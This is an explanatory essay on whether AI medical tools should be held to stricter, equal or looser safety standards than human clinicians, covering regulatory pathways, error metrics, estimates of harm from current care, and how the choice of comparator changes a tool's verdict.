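# Should AI medical tools meet a stricter safety standard than human medicine?

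## What it means to hold AI and doctors to different standards

Before patients can rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) tool, someone has to decide how safe it must be. In a hospital this is often a committee; for a whole country it is a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The decision-makers know roughly what the tool does, have some test results, and know, or should find out, how often doctors get the same task wrong. They must use this information to set a safety standard, or bar, which is the level of safety, and of evidence for it, that the tool must reach before it may affect anyone's treatment.

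Human medicine has its own standards, which need not match those for AI. A double standard exists when a committee asks more, or less, of an AI system than of a human doing the same task. The term is neutral in this debate, since there may be good reasons for a double standard. Philosophers first argued about whether an AI system must be more transparent than a human about how it reaches a decision. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) extended the debate to accuracy, which more directly affects whether patients are harmed.

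### What "a higher bar" can mean

Calls for a stricter standard often combine several demands, and a tool can meet one without meeting the others. The simplest demand is that AI make fewer errors than doctors. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) set a target of 85% for the software's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it correctly identifies. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked into the eye with a lens and a light had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading scale. The software therefore had to do better than those specialists had done, although they saw different patients, and a direct comparison might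 have shown a smaller difference.

A committee can also require more evidence before use without changing the error rate it tolerates. Regulators require rather little evidence for most medical AI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three to a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Manufacturers may have unpublished studies. The team also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so this lack of evidence may be common to medical devices in general. New doctors also receive their licences without trial evidence that their patients live longer.

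A committee can also impose extra duties on AI tools whatever their error rate, such as explaining their decisions. When no doctor stands between the software and the patient, the Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* raises the expectation that the system explain its decisions directly to the patient, and treats disclosure that it is artificial as a minimum. Human supervision is more contested. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

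Emanuel and Khosla (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, take the opposite view. They argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, adding a doctor to catch its mistakes tends to make the results worse. If they are right about a given task, a committee that insists on supervision there sets a stricter requirement but causes more errors. They forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030, but a committee cannot use that forecast to decide what to do with a particular tool. Whyte replies partly on a different point, doubting that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine at all.

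### Counting errors

"Fewer errors" is also ambiguous, because a diagnostic tool can either miss disease or flag people who don't have it. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes have their eyes screened and 120 have retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist. That share is close to the 12.3% that *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports from a trial of a rival system, AEYE-DS. Suppose also that the tool exactly meets the two targets in the IDx-DR trial, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool correctly clears.

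| | Disease present (120 people) | Disease absent (880 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool refers the patient | 102 true positives | 154 false positives |
| Tool clears the patient | 18 false negatives | 726 true negatives |

A false negative is a sick person the tool clears, and a false positive is a person without the disease it flags. The tool flags 102 of the 120 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 85%, and clears 726 of the 880 people without it, a specificity of 82.5%. Because healthy people far outnumber sick ones, only about 40% of the 256 people the tool flags have the disease.

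False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the patient-safety criterion for IDx-DR because an eye specialist examines everyone the software refers. A false positive therefore leads to an unnecessary visit, while a false negative may mean that a patient misses the chance of early treatment. This ranking applies to screening. If software started a patient on a drug without a clinician's approval, a false positive could injure the patient directly.

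This is also why a single accuracy figure is a poor safety standard. Mainz and colleagues define accuracy as correct predictions divided by all predictions, and they chose it because it allows a direct comparison between people and machines. The tool in the table has an accuracy of (102 + 726) / 1,000, or 82.8%. A program that cleared everybody would score 88% while missing all 120 sick patients. A committee does better to set separate standards for sensitivity and specificity, because a manufacturer can usually raise sensitivity by making the software quicker to refer patients, but doing so lowers specificity.

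### Relative and absolute standards

An absolute standard is a fixed number that a tool must reach, such as 85% sensitivity. Under a relative standard, the tool must instead be no worse than a comparator, such as the doctors who would otherwise do the work.

Absolute standards are harder to apply than they look. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared the software's output with an expert reading centre's assessment. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and correctly identified 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, the estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, above the 85% target. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could well be below 85%. The trial's formal test was easier to pass, since it required only that the data rule out a sensitivity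 below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

In the first AEYE-DS trial, the goals were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and even the lower ends of the confidence intervals (83.3% and 88.2%) exceeded them. Judged by those lower ends, the AEYE-DS result is the stronger one, even though its sensitivity goal was lower than 85%. A committee that requires "at least 85%" therefore has to specify whether the best estimate or the lowest plausible value must reach 85%.

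Relative standards have a different weakness, which is that they are too low when the doctors used for comparison perform poorly. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, ophthalmologists with a sensitivity of 33% would find about 40 of the 120 sick people, and ophthalmologists with a sensitivity of 73% would find about 88. A tool that found 60 would pass against the first group and fail against the second. An absolute standard avoids this problem but doesn't account for the care patients would otherwise get. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. For someone who would otherwise have had no examination, a tool with 80% sensitivity is a large improvement, but a minimum of 85% would rule it out.

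Some proposals combine the two. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that an AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. This standard is relative, so it would change as the candidates improved or declined. The system would then treat patients while clinicians supervised it and reviewed its cases, before it received a licence for a limited set of tasks, renewable every year or two.

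### How society vets doctors and products

Bergman's plan borrows from how society controls doctors, mostly by vetting the person. In the United States, a doctor needs an accredited degree, passes national board examinations and trains under supervision before practising alone. Hospitals then decide which procedures each clinician may perform and can withdraw permission. State medical boards investigate complaints and can suspend or revoke a licence. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* lists these checks beside possible equivalents for AI.

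A licensed doctor must also meet the standard of care, the legal test of what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden calls this a "standard of reasonableness" in Fronteras Desk's *A prescription for better AI in medicine*, meaning that doctors need good reasons for their decisions but don't have to be right every time. A harmed patient can sue for malpractice, but generally has to show that the care fell below the standard and that the lapse caused the harm. So a doctor can miss a cancer and still have met the standard. The standard also changes over time, and a June 2026 commentary in Physicians Practice suggests that as AI spreads, juries may come to judge doctors against care that uses it.

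Medical products are assessed differently from doctors. Before selling a new drug, its maker must show that it is safe and effective in clinical trials, typically large randomised ones. Makers of the highest-risk devices must also supply clinical evidence. The requirements for most other devices are lighter. Under the FDA's 510(k) pathway, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counts 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to June 2024, of which 924 came through 510(k). Another 22 took the De Novo route for new kinds of device, and four went through full premarket approval.

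The FDA regulates medical products but, as *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) points out, it does not regulate the practice of medicine. IDx-DR could not have reached a clinic until its sensitivity for retinopathy had been measured, whereas licensing boards do not measure a new ophthalmologist's sensitivity before letting them see patients. But IDx-DR has only one task, while a medical licence covers thousands. Examiners never test most of these, so licensing relies on the assumption that training carries over from the tested tasks to the rest.

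AI tools fall between these arrangements. Narrow software such as IDx-DR fits the product model well enough. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, can take on almost any medical question. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that this breadth strains rules designed for well-defined tasks, and they favour licensing. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress when they wrote, would go further and let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off.

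The FDA has moved somewhat in this direction. In a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, it suggested a "competency assessment" for generative AI devices, based loosely on how physicians train and qualify. Devices would take benchmark tests outside the clinic, and their performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. The paper is a request for comment and is not binding. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency had received more than 500 responses by November, with competing advice.

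An exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but passing it is informative because people who can answer its questions can usually handle much that it didn't test. It is not yet clear whether the same is true of language models. This weakens the analogy and is a reason to want the supervised period as well as the exam.

### Advisory and autonomous tools

How much a committee should ask of a tool also depends on what happens after the software gives its answer. An advisory tool gives a finding or suggestion to a clinician, who then decides. An autonomous tool's decision takes effect without a clinician approving it first. IDx-DR is autonomous, since clinic staff with four hours of training take the photographs and no clinician needs to read them. But its decision is a small one. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* stresses that the software identifies people who need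 a specialist and leaves the final diagnosis to that specialist. A committee should ask more of an autonomous prescriber, because a patient could take a drug it prescribed by mistake.

Mainz and colleagues observe that advisory use is usually easier to justify because a human remains in the loop. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper similarly considers where a tool falls between merely informing someone and acting autonomously, along with the consequences of a wrong output. European device law also considers consequences, placing software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, and in Class III where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

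Advice and decisions are hard to separate in practice. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law distinguishes them by the manufacturer's intended purpose, while the software's actual influence depends on how people behave. If a doctor in a busy clinic accepts every suggestion, an advisory tool is in effect making the decisions, though no committee approved it for that use. It would be sensible for a committee to ask how often clinicians overrule the tool, and whether they are right when they do, before counting their presence as a safeguard.

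### The positions and the order of the judgement

On the higher-bar view, an AI tool should be safer than the clinicians it would replace, or come with stronger evidence or extra duties, because its risks are newer and harder to foresee. On the equal-bar view, the same tolerance for error should apply to AI and clinicians. Rowe (2026) argues in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* that if the possibility of error disqualifies AI, it should disqualify the existing health system too. Mainz and colleagues defend the lower-bar view, that it can sometimes be right to use an AI system somewhat less accurate than the available doctors if it is cheap or fast enough to do more good overall.

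A committee can set stricter requirements for AI than for doctors in some respects and not in others. It might accept an error rate equal to doctors', require far more evidence than any doctor supplies, and waive supervision for low-risk tasks.

To set a standard for an AI medical tool, a regulator first needs an estimate of how much harm current care does, since "as safe as doctors" means little without one. It must then decide what to compare the tool with, because the best specialist, the average doctor and no care at all set very different standards. Only then can it weigh the arguments for holding AI to a stricter or looser standard than doctors: whether familiar risks deserve more tolerance than new ones, whether machine errors differ in kind from human ones, whether a tool must give reasons for its output, and whether speed or low cost can make up for lost accuracy. The regulator has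 to express the resulting standard as a number that a trial can test, including how large a shortfall still counts as "no worse", and the standard has to fit what the law and the public will accept. Utah, where a new law allows AI to prescribe some drugs, has already had to face these questions in practice.

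## How much harm current medical care does

For many of the tasks that AI tools would do, nobody has measured how well clinicians perform. There is plenty of research on the harm that medical care does as a whole, but the estimates vary a lot depending on whether researchers count every error or only the injuries that better care would have prevented. They also depend on whether the data come from patients' records, autopsy findings, malpractice claims or incident reports filed by hospital staff.

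### Harm in hospital

The best hospital figures come from chart review. Nurses search a random sample of medical records for clues that something went wrong, such as a fall. Doctors then read the flagged records and decide whether care harmed the patient and whether the harm was preventable. In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), reviewers did this for 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event, meaning an injury from medical care, in 23.6% of admissions. They found at least one preventable adverse event in 6.8% of admissions, and one that was both preventable and serious or worse in 1.0%.

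Figures for preventable harm are more useful than figures for all harm when comparing current care with AI, because some patients react badly to the right drug at the right dose, whoever prescribes it.

*Adverse Events in Hospitals*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospital care harmed 25% of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Preventable harm affected 13% of the 770. A review in The BMJ pooled 70 studies from around the world and found that 6% of patients suffered preventable harm and about 7 in 1,000 suffered severe preventable harm, according to the Lown Institute's *One in twenty patients exposed to preventable harm, new analysis finds*.

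Medicines cause more of this harm than anything else: 39% of the adverse events in Massachusetts and 43% of the harm among the Medicare patients. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings* pools 81 observational studies of 285,687 patients and estimates that medicines caused preventable harm to 3% of them, with a confidence interval of 2% to 4%. The figure was 11% in care for elderly patients and 7% in intensive care. Results varied between studies by far more than chance would explain, so a committee judging a prescribing tool for a nursing home should not use 3% as its baseline.

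### Diagnostic error

Diagnostic errors are harder to count, because a missed diagnosis may leave no trace in the record. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the charts of 347 patients from the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals. They found a diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%), and in five of those the error did major harm, such as death or permanent disability. Earlier studies of inpatients, many of them in high-risk groups, gave rates from 5% to 23%.

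These rates depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. The two Swiss reviewers, working separately, both found an error in only 18 patients. They identified most of the remaining cases by discussing records they had first disagreed about. Their kappa score was 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Autopsies can reveal diseases that doctors missed. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) reports that pooled autopsy studies attribute 8.4% of hospital deaths to misdiagnosis, with a range of 5.2% to 13.1%. But most US hospitals now perform few autopsies, and they may choose the puzzling cases. Malpractice claims can show how errors happen and which diseases are involved, but they can't supply an error rate because they leave out harmed patients who don't sue.

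The evidence is thinner outside hospitals. *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* cites an estimated diagnostic error rate of 5.08% for US outpatients, or about 12 million adults a year.

### Why estimates of deaths differ tenfold

*Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) estimates that medical error causes 251,454 deaths a year in US hospitals, which would make it the country's third leading cause of death. Fortune (2026) still gave a figure of roughly 250,000 in April. Reviews that start by examining deaths produce estimates closer to 25,000.

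Makary and Daniel averaged four earlier estimates, without collecting new data, and scaled the result to all US hospital admissions in 2013. One of the four estimates came from a study with nine deaths among 795 admissions, a rate of 1.13%. The US has about 36 million hospital stays a year, so that rate implies over 400,000 deaths. If the researchers had found five deaths, the same calculation would have given about 225,000, and fifteen deaths would have given about 675,000.

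Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, identify problems besides the small numbers. Most of the underlying studies were designed to count adverse events and had no stated method for deciding whether an error had caused a death or only preceded it. They give the example of a patient with organ failure from sepsis who develops a rash from an antibiotic that had caused an allergic reaction before. The rash is a preventable harm, but if the patient dies a week later, it is probably not the cause. Makary and Daniel also applied some death rates from Medicare patients to everyone in hospital, including the one admission in ten that is for childbirth. About 700,000 people die in US hospitals each year, so Makary and Daniel's total implies that error accounts for more than a third of those deaths.

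Other high estimates have similar weaknesses. According to Scientific American's *How Many Die from Medical Mistakes in U.S. Hospitals?*, the researcher John James used mostly the same studies to reach an estimate of 210,000 deaths, then more than doubled it to 440,000 to allow for errors that medical records miss.

A more direct method is to have doctors review the records of patients who died in hospital and judge whether each death was more likely than not preventable. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight such studies, covering 12,503 deaths. Reviewers judged 3.1% of the deaths preventable, which corresponds to about 22,000 a year in the US. Among patients who had been expected to live more than three months, the US figure was about 7,150. A Dutch national review of 2,998 hospital deaths, *Adverse events at the end of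 life of hospital patients*, similarly found potentially preventable adverse events in about 4% of them.

The lower estimate is much better supported for deaths in hospital, but it may still be somewhat too low. None of the eight studies was American, the reviewers agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.40 to 0.49), and chart review tends to overlook missed diagnoses. Shojania has separately estimated that about 5% of US hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that, if caught, might have changed the outcome.

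### Deaths and disabilities from misdiagnosis

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that misdiagnosis leads to 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year in the US. They based this total on estimates for individual diseases. For stroke, hospital data gave 952,000 cases a year. Clinical studies suggest that doctors miss the diagnosis or make it late in 17.5% of these cases, or about 166,000. The team estimated that 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000, have a missed or late diagnosis and suffer serious harm.

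The same calculation for 15 dangerous diseases gave 403,000 people. Adding all other vascular events, infections and cancers, at average error rates, raised the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical research had suggested that these three categories account for 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate that misdiagnosis seriously harms 795,000 people. About 371,000 of them die.

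The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting disease cases lowers the total to 549,000. I worry less about that range than about how to interpret the total.

The team's harm rate covers patients whose diagnosis was wrong or late and who then suffered serious harm from the disease. Some of them would have died or become disabled even with a correct, timely diagnosis, and the team accepts that the preventable share is uncertain. The death toll would also be 14% of all US deaths, well above the 8.4% in the autopsy studies.

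Part of the gap between 371,000 deaths and Rodwin's 22,000 exists because Rodwin and colleagues looked only at deaths in hospital. But Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that about 105,000 hospital inpatients die from misdiagnosis, so a large disagreement remains. A committee can reasonably conclude that misdiagnosis does serious harm on a large scale, without treating 795,000 as the number of people whom perfect diagnosis would save.

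### What the averages hide

Error rates differ widely between clinical settings and between groups of clinicians doing the same job. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Honor of Patient Safety Day, Four Recommendations to Improve Healthcare Outcomes* cites a study of outpatient care in which 7% of patients had an adverse event, with rates ranging from 1.8% to 23.6% between settings. Ophthalmologists' average sensitivity for retinopathy was 33% in one study and 73% in another. If half the doctors in a hospital miss 5% of cases and the other half miss 17%, a tool that misses 11% matches the average but would be worse for the first group's patients and better for the second's.

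A single doctor's error rate may also change over a long shift, which an average doesn't show. In the Swiss data, Marx and colleagues found errors in 17% of patients admitted by day and 14% of those admitted at night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But time of admission is a poor measure of tiredness, because "night" in the study began at 5 p.m., when some doctors would have just started work, and several clinicians see each patient over a hospital stay. To compare rested and tired doctors, researchers would need to record how long each one had been working when making the decision.

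Error rates also vary with the type of patient. In the same study, doctors made diagnostic errors in 21% of patients with three or more active conditions and 9% of the others. A tool tested mainly on healthier people could therefore appear safer than the doctors only because its cases were easier.

### Delayed and absent care

Hospital chart reviews leave out people who never reach a hospital. Research on treatable deaths, which timely and effective health care could have averted, gives some idea of the harm these people suffer. *Avoidable mortality for people with disabilities* reports that 22% of deaths among people with disabilities were treatable, compared with 11% among people without disabilities. These figures include deaths from bad care as well as from late or absent care. The share for people with disabilities ranged from 9% to 37% between two British studies.

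For some diseases, the harm from delay is clearer. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite research linking a correct initial diagnosis to a roughly fivefold reduction in death or disability from ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) and a roughly twofold reduction for a ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm. Some of that difference may arise because unusual cases are harder to recognise and to treat. If a tool would reach people who now wait for care or go without it, a committee should include the harm of waiting in its estimate of the harm current care does, whatever comparator it chooses.

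### Why a national rate is no baseline for one task

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that the average rate of missed or late diagnosis is 11.1% across the three main disease categories, but the rate varies widely by disease.

| Disease | US cases a year | Missed or diagnosed late |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% |
| Breast cancer | 235,000 | 8.9% |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% |
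| Aortic aneurysm or dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% |

An AI tool that missed 10% of cases of every disease would beat the national average. But if hospitals relied on it, it would miss about 124,000 heart attacks a year, compared with about 19,000 that doctors miss now. It would miss only about 1,400 spinal abscesses, compared with more than 8,000 that doctors miss now.

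The national figures also count only missed and late diagnoses, so they can't be used to set a limit on a tool's false alarms. Some are also based on weak evidence. A US government report suggested that emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that this figure was extrapolated from four small studies outside the US. A hospital considering a stroke tool would do better to measure how often its own clinicians miss strokes and how often they wrongly suspect one, checking them against the same final diagnosis it will use to judge the tool.

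Researchers often have test results for AI but no comparable results for clinicians. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 AI models on 142 questions about rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which patients qualify for a subsidised drug. Answering from memory, the models scored between 51.5% and 92.7% overall and averaged 56% on the drug subsidy questions. No clinicians have taken the test, so Epstein, a general practitioner, says the 56% can't yet be called better or worse than ordinary practice.

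The benchmark does contain one accidental example of human error. Epstein had based an answer about rheumatic fever on a 2017 article, although a 2020 guideline had changed the rule. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong until Epstein corrected the key. One mistake isn't enough to estimate how often doctors rely on old rules, but it is a good reason to measure that before deciding what score a model needs.

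### Mistakes in comparing AI with doctors

A common mistake is to search actively for AI errors but rely on complaints or incident reports for human ones. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, HHS OIG investigators identified harm events in Medicare patients' records and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had logged them. The hospitals had not logged 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had logged another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The most common reason for not logging an event was that staff had not considered it harm. In 2012, HHS OIG had put the share that hospitals missed at 86%.

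Suppose an AI tool and a group of doctors each harm 100 patients. If auditors check every AI decision but count the doctors' harm from incident reports, they might record 100 cases against the tool and about 50 against the doctors. If they relied on complaints instead of incident reports, they would probably find even fewer of the doctors' cases.

The choice of reviewer can distort the comparison in the same way. *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity* describes a study of severe bleeding in childbirth in which external reviewers judged 55% of cases preventable and internal reviewers 22%. The same reviewers should therefore judge both the AI's cases and the doctors', ideally without knowing which are which.

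A model's score on test questions also should not be compared with doctors' error rates in practice. Answering 92.7% of Epstein's questions correctly does not show that a model is safer than Swiss doctors who make a diagnostic error in 15% of patients. The questions are short written cases with one checkable answer, whereas the doctors had to diagnose real patients, many of whom had several illnesses at once.

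Laboratory tests can also make AI look worse than it would be in use. Epstein notes that prescribing software already supplies most of the subsidy details that Australian doctors need, while the models had to answer from memory. When Epstein gave the models the exact text of the relevant rule, every model scored at least 90% on the questions used for that comparison. A real product might retrieve the wrong rule or an old one, so it could be much less accurate. A fair test would give doctors and models the same questions and the reference software that each would have in the clinic.

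## Choosing what an AI tool is compared with

The same test result can make an AI tool look safe or dangerous, depending on what a committee compares the tool with. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists "What is the comparator?" as one of seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool. Possible answers include usual care, an older risk score and nothing at all. Researchers tend to compare tools with the doctors they can recruit, working under conditions they can control. Those doctors may provide better or worse care than a tool's future patients would otherwise get.

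### How the verdict changes

A hypothetical triage tool decides whether people with worrying symptoms need urgent care. Of every 100 people with a serious condition, it wrongly tells 8 that they can wait. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Comparator | Serious cases missed per 100 | Result for the tool, which misses 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless expert panel | 0 | Worse by 8 |
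| Specialist | 5 | Worse by 3 |
| Clinician using the tool | 6 | Worse by 2 |
| Average clinician | 12 | Better by 4 |
| Patient left alone | 60 | Better by 52 |
| Best clinician reasonably available | Varies with place and time | Varies |

A committee would let the tool work on its own if it compared the tool with the average clinician or no care, but not if it compared it with the panel, the specialist or a clinician using the tool. If the committee chose the best clinician reasonably available, that might mean the specialist at a large hospital on a weekday and an average clinician at a small hospital at night, so the same tool would fail in the first setting and pass in the second.

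In practice, the alternative to the tool differs between patients. Suppose 90 of the 100 people with serious conditions would have seen the specialist and 10 would have had no care. Current arrangements then miss 4.5 of the 90 and 6 of the 10, or 10.5 in all. Giving everyone the tool would cut that to 8, and it would reduce total misses as long as more than about 5.5 of the 100 would otherwise go without care. But the 90 would be worse off, because the tool would miss 7.2 of them and the specialist 4.5. The committee can avoid this by offering the tool only to people who have no specialist to see.

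The table counts only misses, so a committee also needs the same comparison for false alarms.

### Panels, specialists and averages

Researchers need expert panels to establish the right answer to each case before they can score a tool or a clinician. Because the panel's answers count as correct, the panel always gets a perfect score. In one study of emergency patients in Boston, two doctors settled each patient's true diagnosis by reading the whole medical record, including notes from follow-up visits, which a doctor in an emergency department doesn't have. A committee that required a tool to match such a panel could reject one that makes fewer mistakes than any working doctor. Comparison with the panel is still useful because it shows how much harm would remain even if a tool beat the average clinician, such as the harm to the 8 people whom the triage tool misses.

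The best specialist is a sensible comparison for patients who already have one. Someone treated at a leading heart hospital has good reason to refuse a tool that misses more heart disease than the hospital's cardiologists do. Most other patients receive care that doesn't meet that standard.

The average clinician better represents typical care and is a suitable comparison for a national regulator, who can't know which doctor each patient would see. A hospital, however, can measure how well its own staff perform. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues for AI systems as teammates of doctors, says a system called PathFinder outperformed average pathologists at diagnosing melanoma. That would be a poor reason for a hospital to replace its pathologists if they are much better than average.

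### The best clinician reasonably available

Mainz and colleagues compare an AI system with the best human who could reasonably have made the decision if the system had not. They limit the comparison to humans who are reasonably available because even an outstanding clinician needs time off and can't make every decision. They choose the best of these because some available clinicians may not be very accurate, which makes them a poor test of whether AI should replace them. The business professor Ethan Mollick proposes a similar comparison for AI in general in *The Best Available Human Standard* (One Useful Thing).

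I think care from the best available clinician is the most useful human comparator, because that is the care a patient could actually have had. But Mainz and colleagues say that in practice the comparator will often be whoever the system replaced. If that person was the only clinician in the area and was not very good, requiring the "best" leaves the standard as low as the one Mainz and colleagues wanted to avoid. A committee could deal with this by also setting an absolute minimum standard.

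Availability also depends partly on decisions by the people who want to buy the tool. A hospital that stops hiring night-time radiologists can truthfully say that no radiologist is available at night. To prevent this, a committee could define the comparator as the staffing that existed before anyone proposed the tool. Where no clinician is available at all, the definition provides no comparator.

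### When the alternative is no care

In *Compared with What?*, a 2024 essay in the New England Journal of Medicine, Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, argues that AI should be compared with the health care people actually have, including its errors and shortages. In Timmerman Report's *Attia and Kohane examine what it takes to drive AI* (2024), he says that almost no medical students now plan to become primary care doctors, and that Mass General and Brigham, two Boston hospitals, had announced that they were not seeing new primary care patients. In such places there is "literally no doctor to replace". He suggests filling the gap with nurse practitioners and physician assistants who use AI, which would not leave patients alone with software.

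John Whyte of the American Medical Association took the opposite view, telling Axios he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people probably wouldn't, because doctors are available there. Whyte and Kohane can both be right, since they are considering patients with different alternatives.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the harm of doing nothing. Their NOHARM benchmark, which they expanded in 2026, uses 100 cases adapted from messages in which Stanford primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. For each case, three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated how much good or harm would come from each of about 40 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An AI system made a severe error if it left out an action that all three considered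 vital or recommended one that all three considered severely harmful.

The 24 AI systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system did better than inaction. But 37% probably overstates the danger of going without care for most people, because a doctor had already decided that these patients needed a specialist's advice, and the reviewers then looked for clinically significant cases. The percentages also describe what might happen if someone followed the advice exactly, and nobody tracked real patients to see who was harmed.

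More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This makes AI compare more favourably with no care, because even an incomplete plan gives the patient some of the care they need. It is less reassuring if the patient would otherwise have seen a competent doctor who would have filled the gaps.

A committee should compare an AI tool with no care only for people who would otherwise get none. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* says that one in three people now ask AI about their health, many citing the cost of care, and warns that overconfidence in these tools may lead people to delay or avoid seeing a doctor. For patients who would have seen a clinician but use the tool instead, the right comparison is with the clinician. The tool's benefit also depends on whether people can act on its advice, since correctly telling someone to go to hospital does little good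 if they can't get there or can't afford it.

The physician Robert Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to be the top tier of care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class", a view that *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* disputes. A longer-term worry is that if regulators approve a weak tool because an area has no doctors, officials may feel less pressure to recruit any. An approval that expires after a few years would at least force someone to check whether the alternative is still no care.

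### Doctors tested outside their normal work

Published studies often use comparators that don't match any of these candidates well. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior doctors on 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and the doctors read the same written records from three points in each patient's visit and listed the most likely diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from AI. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

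| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model did best relative to the doctors when the least information was available. By the time patients were admitted, it was right in 62 cases, and the two doctors were right in 60 and 53. Its lead was therefore two cases or nine, depending on which doctor it is compared with. Two doctors are too few to represent the average clinician or to identify the best one.

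*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that both doctors were internal medicine specialists giving a second opinion from the records, without seeing the patient. You Can Know Things objects that neither was an emergency physician. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to suggest diagnoses, whereas emergency doctors also have to make decisions in real time and manage the patient. These doctors are a reasonable comparator if a hospital wants software that reads the record and offers a second opinion, but much less useful for judging whether software could replace the doctor at the bedside.

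All the patients in the sample had been admitted to the hospital, so the results can't show how often o1 would suspect serious disease in people the emergency department could safely have sent home. Recognizing those people is a large part of triage.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, 16 months before Science published the paper. Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models have superseded the version they mainly tested, and they expect performance to hold up or improve. A committee deciding in December 2026 would be considering models up to two years newer, so the study probably understates what AI can do on this task.

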